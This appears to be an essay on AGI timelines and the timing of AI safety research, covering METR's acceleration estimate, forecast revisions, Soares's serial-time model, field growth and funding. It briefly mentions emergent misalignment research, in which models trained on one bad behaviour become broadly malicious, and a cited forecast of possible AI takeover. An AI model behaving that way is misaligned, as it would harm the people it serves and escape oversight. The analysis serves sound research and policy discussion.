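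In November, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that replaces human researchers would have to choose what to study, so these failures matter more to the forecasts for 2027 than another doubling of the time horizon on programming tasks would.

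### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence within 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later because each of their distributions had a long tail of later dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's authors, put Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion at 2028 and the other authors' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

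The group then focused on an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
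|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo mid 2028, Lifland mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: likely during 2027 |
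| 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

In April, the medians moved partly because new models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons. But Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. On a plain exponential trend, that removes 1.6 doublings, which accounts for about six months of the roughly 18-month revision. So perhaps a third of the change came from a new opinion about what the milestone requires.

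Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that avoids time horizons. It starts from coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that U − 1 grows exponentially. If U − 1 doubles every D months, then

months until Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U at the milestone − 1) / (U now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. These give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. The date depends a lot on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average of 4, which would move the date to about September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were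 less likely to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029.

The August forecasts were also much less certain than their medians suggest. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, even though the forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also compared events with the group's original scenario, and found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. This is a good record for a scenario that many people considered extreme, but at those rates the scenario's dates would still have slipped past 2027.

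### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The large change in November came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data over about 11 weeks and interview staff. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

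METR's twofold speed-up compares Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its pace from March 2024 until then. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the older pace. The published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the index that Cunningham and colleagues used. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

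The published numbers are fairly sensitive to the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anyone looking only at public models could also see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of the stronger evidence.

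Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, trusted METR's figures enough to change their forecast within a week. They converted the figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, or about 2^0.8. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

They then tried several ways of estimating when SAR would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Among the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median was February 2027. But the model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, so these runs were its most unusual ones and are a poor guide to what would follow. The forecasters looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Most of the extrapolations rely on METR's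 estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the speed of overall progress requires a far larger speed-up in research work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units a year to four and training compute still adds one, algorithms must add three, which is three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

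Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to

√(labour × experimental compute).

Tripling it without extra experimental compute therefore takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that Anthropic's researchers now need an uplift of about 10. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 12 in informal Slack polls, and Cotra sees the match as support for METR's estimate. A simple extrapolation of compounding progress gives superintelligence within a year.

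### Reasons to doubt the 2027 dates

Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises objections, one of which concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR measured AI's effect on AI research, and many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate that research. They doubt that an automated researcher could quickly master everything else, because it would need data from fields where data are slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on this point, so it should not change their minds. This is a good objection to the TED-AI forecast, but it does not apply to the SAR forecast.

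Another objection is that extra experimental compute may explain much of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, so Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably did. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual amount of experimental compute raises overall progress 1.24-fold with no change in how much AI helps. Under Cotra's formula, this doubling also halves the labour uplift needed, from 9 to 4.5. Companies can shift computing power to experiments only until there is none left to take from other uses, so a speed-up caused by this shift would fade sooner than one caused by AI doing the research.

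Tadepalli also finds the reported uplifts hard to believe. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12. The survey was at a different company, but it covers roughly the right period because GPT-5.2 came out soon after Anthropic's acceleration began. It is strong evidence that self-reported multiples are too high. It does not explain why Anthropic's models improved faster, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat above the survey's figure.

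A pseudonymous writer proposed a different cause in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), posted after METR's report. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have been late to train reasoning models at scale. Coding agents cannot explain the 2024 change, because they were not yet good enough. METR's account is partly compatible with this, since Lorica reports that METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025 and that the 80% applied to the current acceleration. But if late adoption is still the main cause, there is no reason to expect a further doubling.

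Several people accepted METR's finding without accepting all of the AI Futures dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence for shorter timelines, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating once AI research was fully automated.

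### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

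One possible reason is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Loss fell by 0.022 a year in the four years before the break, or about 0.09 in all. If nearly all of that came in the first two years, before progress stalled, the normal rate was about 0.044 a year. After the break, loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months. Spread over those nine months and the two stalled years, that is 0.043 a year, almost exactly the normal rate. The calculation assumes a complete stall, which is probably too extreme, but it shows that a sevenfold change in slope need not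 mean a sevenfold change in the pace of research.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes AI useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Broader measures of ability, including ECI, did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, the text they produce while working on a problem. The loss figures are therefore good evidence that pretraining had not run out of improvements by 2026, but weak evidence for any particular date for AGI.

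### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself, and found that most of the forecasts had been too slow. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. These results don't support discounting the dates in 2027 on the grounds that forecasters usually expect AI to improve too fast.

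| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
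| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of a 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last miss is by far the largest. In December 2024, the median researcher expected a wait of about 29 years, but the wait was less than two. Todd also did badly on this question, giving the event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He explains the misses partly by forecasters' uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, which led them to predict something between the old trend and the new.

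Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

### How far the record counts against a slow AGI

The record seriously weakens one version of the hard-problem argument, which holds that AI will fail at difficult intellectual work for decades because the work is difficult. Most experts would have ranked research mathematics among the most difficult such work, and AI reached it about 27 years before their median forecast. Anyone who still thinks AGI is distant needs a reason that does not apply equally to mathematics.

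Most of the forecasting misses concern benchmarks and other tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are the tasks where reinforcement learning works best. The panel's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation that AI masters last. METR's judgement tasks and the small effects on employment both suggest that the last occupations could take much longer.

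The panel's dates may still be too late. Its members answered before September's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, and superforecasters had been the slowest group in Todd's comparison. If the experts overestimated the wait by a factor of two, their median would move from 2050 to 2038, which is Ord's median for transformative AI. They would have to be off by a factor of about 15 for the median to fall at the end of 2027. The 2024 survey's forecast for mathematics was off by a factor of about 17, but it would be strange to assume such a large error for a much broader milestone.

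The AI Futures forecasts have a different weakness: they change quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder shifted to a date about two years earlier between December 2025 and August 2026, and the whole group revised its forecasts again in November because of a single report whose main evidence few people can see. Another report could move the dates later.

Even so, a sceptic has to give these forecasts some weight. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project has only a one in five chance of being right, and who otherwise rules out TED-AI before 2028, should still put the chance of TED-AI by then at 7% to 13%. Ord's much broader distribution gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years of March 2026, and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. On this evidence, a wait of 20 years is still quite possible, but it would be a mistake to count on it.

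## How calendar time turns into safety results

If AGI takes another 20 years, the amount of safety research finished by then will depend on how much of the work can be done in parallel. Some tasks go faster with more people, but others need serial time, which is calendar time that extra staff cannot shorten, because each step builds on the last. As long as people rather than AI systems do most of the research, the value of an extra year depends largely on how long these sequences of steps are.

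### Soares's toy model

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, described a toy model. Suppose that aligning an AGI requires 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares thought 1,800 people over ten years more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also gives 900 person-years.) The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. Different people can work on the chains at the same time, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years.

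With AGI 26 years away, all the work can be finished with a year to spare. If AGI arrives two years sooner, all four chains will still need another year. That is fatal even if whatever brought AGI closer also completed all 900 shareable person-years of work.

Soares was answering researchers who say their work does good on balance because it advances alignment more than it advances AI capabilities. He thinks they mostly advance the alignment work that could be split among more people later, while reducing the time left for work that has to be done in sequence.

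Soares thinks that, as a rule of thumb, work is easier to share the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave. With good enough tools for looking inside an artificial mind, many people could study it at once. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is much more serial. Soares points to the history of mathematics and physics, where a field often builds on subtly wrong ideas until a new generation knows the framework well and is young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three such rounds, completing them in even 25 years would be fast.

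### When doubling the staff helps

The toy model generalises easily. Call the longest chain L years, the shareable work W person-years, and the number of effective researchers sharing it N. If both parts start now, then

years to finish = the larger of L and W/N.

With Soares's numbers, L is 25 and W is 900, so W/N equals L when N is 36. The shortage of people determines the finish date until there are 36 researchers, after which the chains determine it.

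Twenty effective researchers would need 45 years for the shareable work, which is far too long if AGI is 26 years away. Doubling them to 40 cuts this to 22.5 years. The chains then finish last, in year 25, so the field is ready 20 years sooner and a year before AGI. Doubling again to 80 gets the shareable work done in about 11 years, but the field still isn't ready until the chains finish in year 25.

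The formula also shows when the trade Soares condemns would be a good one. With the same 20 researchers but chains that take only 15 years, the field needs 45 years if left alone, and AGI arrives after 26. If somebody gives up two years in exchange for all the shareable work, AGI arrives after 24 years and the field is ready after 15. So the objection to the trade depends on the chains being long. Soares picked 25 years as an illustration, and nobody has measured how long they actually take.

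The two parts may have to run one after the other. One defender of Soares's view argued in the comments that nobody yet knows what solving alignment would involve even in principle, and that many engineers could join once somebody had worked this out. The total time is then L + W/N. Going from 40 researchers to 80 does shorten this total, from 47.5 years to about 36. But each shareable piece still takes five years, so no number of people could finish before year 30.

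### Researchers who do not stack

Soares also claims that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled people does not let it finish in about a quarter of the time. Each newcomer who is able to lead a research direction starts a new one instead of joining an existing one. He names five well-known researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and sees hardly any way in which one speeds up another. He thinks assistants and good support might make a leader twice as fast. He has tried several ways to get leaders to work on the same research direction, and all of them failed.

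In the extreme case, every leader's approach would work after 30 years of study. Adding a hundredth leader would then make no difference, because the answer would still come 30 years after the first leader started.

Soares grants that real approaches differ in how long they take, so extra leaders help at least a little. How much they help depends on why the lengths differ. Suppose each approach takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. A single approach takes 30 years on average, the fastest of four takes 24, and the fastest of 16 takes about 21. Suppose instead that success is mostly luck, so each approach has the same chance of succeeding every month, again with an average of 30 years. The fastest of four then takes 7.5 years on average, a quarter of the time for one approach, even if the researchers never speak to each other.

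Trying more approaches also raises the chance that at least one works. If each has a 10% chance of ever succeeding, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten succeeds. That is a good reason to recruit people who pursue their own approaches, even if recruiting them saves no time.

Alignment research contains some of both. In February 2025, researchers reported emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious much more generally. By June, groups from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the MATS training programme had published three papers explaining the effect and showing how to reverse it. Separate groups made quick progress on one problem, but Soares already considered this kind of work shareable because it involves studying the behaviour of existing models, so it does little to refute his claim about new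 concepts. One reader of his post supported that claim by observing that demanding new fields usually need 30 to 40 years to mature, and could think of no group that had managed to speed this up.

### Objections to the serial view

In AI research, as in every field, output doesn't grow in proportion to staff. One critic guessed that if a fifth of all AI researchers left to work on alignment, AGI would arrive only 5% to 10% later, because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and computing power drives half of the progress. Diminishing returns therefore put safety at a disadvantage only if they are steeper in safety than in capabilities. They probably are if Soares is right that alignment still lacks its basic concepts, since engineering is easier to divide among people than theory. Commenters cited the speed of technical progress in wartime.

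The same critic doubted that any chain of alignment work is separate from capabilities work, and compared alignment to the safety of nuclear fusion, which nobody could work out without also working out fusion. Some insights do seem to need real systems of a certain quality. In image recognition, people can make little sense of the patterns that small networks learn from handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those that large networks learn from photographs. If a chain includes a wait for better systems, then L is not fixed. Getting those systems sooner brings the deadline closer but also shortens the chain, so the two years in Soares's example may matter less than he supposes. His model is least reliable here, because it treats the length of the chain as independent of the state of AI.

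Another commenter asked whether building AGI has serial steps too. If it does, its longest chain of steps sets the finish date, and researchers who add only to the shareable part of capabilities work do no harm because they don't bring AGI any closer. This defence works only for people who think AGI still needs several new ideas in sequence. People who expect AGI in 2027 from more computing power and steady engineering can't use it, because they think the serial part is almost over. If they also believe that safety research has 25-year chains, they must conclude that nobody will finish those chains in time unless something slows AGI down.

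### The size of the field

The best count of people working on AI safety, from September 2025, covered the staff of known organisations. It found the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. A similar count in 2022 found about 300 and 100. The total grew by 40% a year between the two counts, but the trend for technical staff since 2010 is slower, at 21% a year.

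Both counts are rough. They leave out many academics and Chinese groups, and they include some people who spend much of their time on other subjects. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated its technical staff at 18 when the count had 10.

By Soares's discount, only one person in twenty does useful work, so the 600 technical researchers amount to about 30 effective ones. If that number grows by 21% a year, they will finish his 900 person-years of shareable work in about ten years, but the chains will take another 15. On his numbers, the field is already close to the size at which hiring stops helping, unless the new people can start or shorten chains.

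Published research has grown much faster than the headcount. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort by subject every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences have accepted since 2019. It found nine safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of the total, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, with one of the three conferences still to come. Most of the growth came from outside the field's own institutions. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with about 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. The headcount therefore leaves out most of these authors.

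Very little of this work is the kind Soares considers most serial. Of 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained model, and 27 were about agent foundations, the general theory of systems that pursue goals. Theorists often publish outside conferences, so 27 is too low. But the 2025 count also included only eight people at the agent-foundations organisations still active. If the bottleneck is conceptual work, nearly all of the growth has been in other kinds of work.

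### Money, computing power and mentors

Funding for AI safety has recently grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

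This spending is less than 2% of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in by July, though it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The inputs to capabilities research are also growing faster than safety staff. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new AI computing capacity has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it would grow 98-fold in five years, while safety staff, at 21% a year, would grow 2.6-fold. One reader of the 2025 count compared growth in the number of researchers instead and still found safety behind, since the number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, which suggests that the field is growing by 30% to 40% a year.

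More money does not quickly produce more researchers. Training fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026, about twice the number in the whole field a year earlier. But many of them are junior, and organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise them, so organisations tend to hire only people who can already work alone. Training an experienced mentor takes years. The field's growth therefore also depends on steps that must happen in sequence, and these will be hardest to speed up in the next few years.

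Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a similar point about funding. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there will hardly be time to start projects and train people to make good use of tens of billions of dollars, so talent will limit how much can be spent well. If automation comes later, funders can increase their spending gradually. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of spending a year, although only part of that would go to AI safety.

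### What growth adds up to

In the past, the effective altruism community, which supplied much of the field's early staff and money, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, as Forethought reports. Suppose the 1,100 people counted in 2025 grow at one of these rates. After t years at growth rate g, the total work done is

person-years = 1,100 × [(1 + g)^t − 1] / g.

| Length of the wait | 10% growth | 25% growth |
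|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3,600 | 4,200 |
| 10 years | 17,500 | 36,600 |
| 20 years | 63,000 | 377,000 |

The growth rate hardly affects the total work done over three years, but it changes the total sixfold over 20. At 25% growth a year, nine-tenths of the work done in 20 years is done in the last ten. If the work is shareable, this is the strongest case for patience.

Fast growth also makes the last years before AGI very valuable. At 25% growth, the last of the 20 years supplies a fifth of all the person-years, so the field would lose a fifth of its work if AGI arrived one year early. Soares's warning about lost time therefore has some force even for people who don't believe in serial chains.

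There is reason to doubt the bottom right figure. It requires about 76,000 people in the final year, not far from the roughly 100,000 who were doing machine-learning research of any kind in 2023. A movement can also die out, or its values can drift, though Forethought would allow for this in the growth rate. Larger fields also get less from each person. If output rises only with the square root of the number of staff, 25% growth in people gives 12% growth in output, and the figures in the right-hand column fall close to those in the left-hand one.

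### How much work is left

Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, drew a scale for the difficulty of AI safety with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) In 2026 an alignment researcher tried to put numbers on the middle marks, counting only safety work for steam engines but all work on rocketry up to the Moon landings.

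| Project | Person-years | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The amount of work is a poor guide to how long it takes. Apollo and the rockets before it took over a hundred times as much labour as steam-engine safety but a third of the time, and NASA did most of that work between 1958 and 1972. More money made the work go faster because so much of it could be divided among many people. P versus NP has used less labour than steam-engine safety, and few people know how to contribute usefully. In the finish-date formula, the scale mostly measures W up to Apollo and L beyond it.

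The researcher compared AI safety with steam-engine safety and the rocketry behind Apollo at the point when each had received about 10,000 person-years of work, a mid-range estimate of the effort spent on AI safety so far. Steam-engine safety reached that point in the 1880s, when it was nearly complete. Rocketry reached it in 1950, when engineers in the United States were still test-firing captured German missiles. AI safety seemed to be between the two, perhaps 10% to 20% of the way to completion.

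The field has grown by roughly 20% a year. If that continues, its accumulated work will grow at the same rate and multiply by 2.5 in five years. If 10% to 20% of the necessary work is done today, 25% to 50% would be done by then, and all of it in 9 to 13 years. Raising growth to 50% a year immediately would bring the five-year figure to between 40% and 80%. If the problem is really the size of Apollo, solving it at 20% growth would take between 27 and 38 years.

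These dates are no more reliable than the 10% to 20% estimate, which the researcher calls a gut feeling. The person-year figures are rough estimates that the language models Claude and ChatGPT made from guessed inputs. Their estimates of how many people the headcounts miss differed by a factor of two or more. The optimism about progress has somewhat better support. Before 2022, many researchers feared that an AI would not share human concepts and would misread even a simple request. Models that learn from human writing have largely removed that worry. But understanding what people want does not make a system care about it, and the researcher agrees that this part of the problem remains.

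Slow early progress on alignment is weak evidence that the problem is hard. A more optimistic writer pointed out in 2023 that the effort spent on alignment until then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so it was no surprise that alignment remained unsolved.

Some people think alignment is impossible. One commenter replied to the optimist that people, companies and states want incompatible things, so no AI could be aligned with all of them, and more years of research would not change that. Another commenter answered that the target can be much lower. An AI that reliably did what almost any ordinary person wanted would not wipe out humanity, and researchers can work towards such an AI without first settling what everyone should want.

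## Safety work that can be done early and work that must wait

Researchers working two years before AGI can probably experiment on the immediate predecessors of the dangerous systems, while those working 20 years before it have to guess what the dangerous systems will be like. Adding up person-years counts both kinds of research equally. If late years are worth much more than early ones, the total time until AGI matters less than how much of it comes after those predecessors exist.

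### Ord's reasons to wait and to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good. He found one reason to wait and four to start early.

The reason to wait is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the largest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. The list of threats has kept changing. Forethought notes that some plausibly important ones, including coups carried out with AI and the gradual loss of human power to machines, have received in-depth public analysis only in the last few years. A researcher in 2014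 would have had trouble directing work at either of these threats.

Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it if it is. This is best done early, since all later work then benefits from the better direction. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. People who make these gains sooner can use them for longer.

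Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Ord thought that money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that an extra hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that growth levels off once the people easiest to reach have joined, and that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

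The last reason to start early is serial depth, the idea behind Soares's chains. Some research has to be done in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so it has to begin early enough to fit in every step. Ord was least certain about this factor. The business examples he knew had time scales of a couple of years at most, whereas Soares assumed 25. If Ord's examples are typical, serial depth is hardly a reason to start decades ahead.

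Ord concluded from all this that course setting, self-improvement and growth should come first, and most direct research on particular risks later. In between, people can gather money and influence, which suffer less from nearsightedness because their owners can redirect them. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. On those dates, most of the risk from AI was still 25 to 35 years away.

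Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as it would be later, and that labour spent on growth or a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If both figures are relative to an hour of late research, an early hour spent on growth was worth over 100 early hours of research.

The tenfold gain from growth depends heavily on how much time is left. If the work gained from an hour of recruitment grows by 21% a year, the rate at which the technical side of the field has grown since 2010, that hour yields about ten hours of work after 12 years but only 1.8 after three. People recruiting in 2014 had 12 years, but someone who now expects AGI in 2029 has about three and, by Ord's reasoning, should be doing the research instead of recruiting.

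Ord made exceptions for early research that helps the field grow or find its direction, for instance by testing whether a risk is credible or by winning academic respect. One reader of the essay went further, arguing that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about research. Another thought that early researchers have more influence because they do a larger share of the total work. A third replied that whoever solves the easy problems leaves harder ones for everyone else, which cancels out the advantage unless early work draws in more people.

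One critic of the essay asked whether 25 to 35 years was really a long time. In 2026 a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the community should have put more into growth and less into research over the past decade. One respondent leaned slightly towards yes, arguing that the community still lacked the talent and power needed to tackle big problems.

### The case that most useful work comes late

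Ord's reason to wait is that researchers will know more later. A simpler reason is that some methods don't work until models are good enough. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. In the discussion, someone recalled expecting two other methods to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller member of the GPT-3 family. These were debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and decomposition, which breaks a question into parts that people can check. The estimate was off by about two orders of magnitude.

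According to the same person, most follow-up work to RLHF did not work that well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working afterwards. Researchers could therefore have postponed it and worked on methods that suit smaller models in the meantime. This is good evidence that timing matters for experiments on a particular technique, but it is less relevant to research that needs no model.

Some people conclude that AI should advance quickly. They argue that if safety work is best done just before someone builds the risky system, the best strategy might be to get close to that system first. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this argument among objections to slowing down.

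The company Conjecture attacked this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), quoting Christiano as an example. Christiano apparently replied, estimating that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though the average gap was smaller. He also thought that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the timeline forward by only about half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of new people all take time.

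On those numbers, the field loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If a fraction r of the lost year comes back, and a late year is worth v early ones, then

net gain from speeding up = r × v − 1, measured in early years.

With r at one half, speeding up breaks even when late years are worth twice as much as early ones. If they are worth ten times as much, speeding up would gain the equivalent of four early years. Christiano took a more limited view, that faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3 and harmful since, although he thought it fairly likely that he would change his mind about 2023. Really good safety work might turn out to have begun only once researchers had systems in which to study the risks.

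The weak part of Christiano's argument is his estimate that r is one half, for which he offered no data. Another commenter had looked with colleagues at data on AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance slowed later progress, though the data set was small and the analysis very preliminary. If that finding is right, r is zero and nobody gets the lost time back.

Conjecture argued that early advances are especially harmful because progress compounds. A critic in the thread replied that this is wrong if capability grows exponentially. When growth is at rate k per year and a discovery multiplies capability by m, AGI arrives ln(m)/k years sooner, whether the discovery comes early or late. The critic is right about the mathematics, which also implies that an early discovery removes years people would have spent with models slightly better than today's, but doesn't shorten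 the time they later spend with near-AGI systems. People who think most useful work comes late will therefore mind the loss less than Soares, whose chains depend on having every year.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept much of the case for doing safety work late but still oppose faster AI development. They say alignment research may depend on frontier systems because results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, and because capable systems may do some of the research. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they learn less from every generation, including those most valuable to study.

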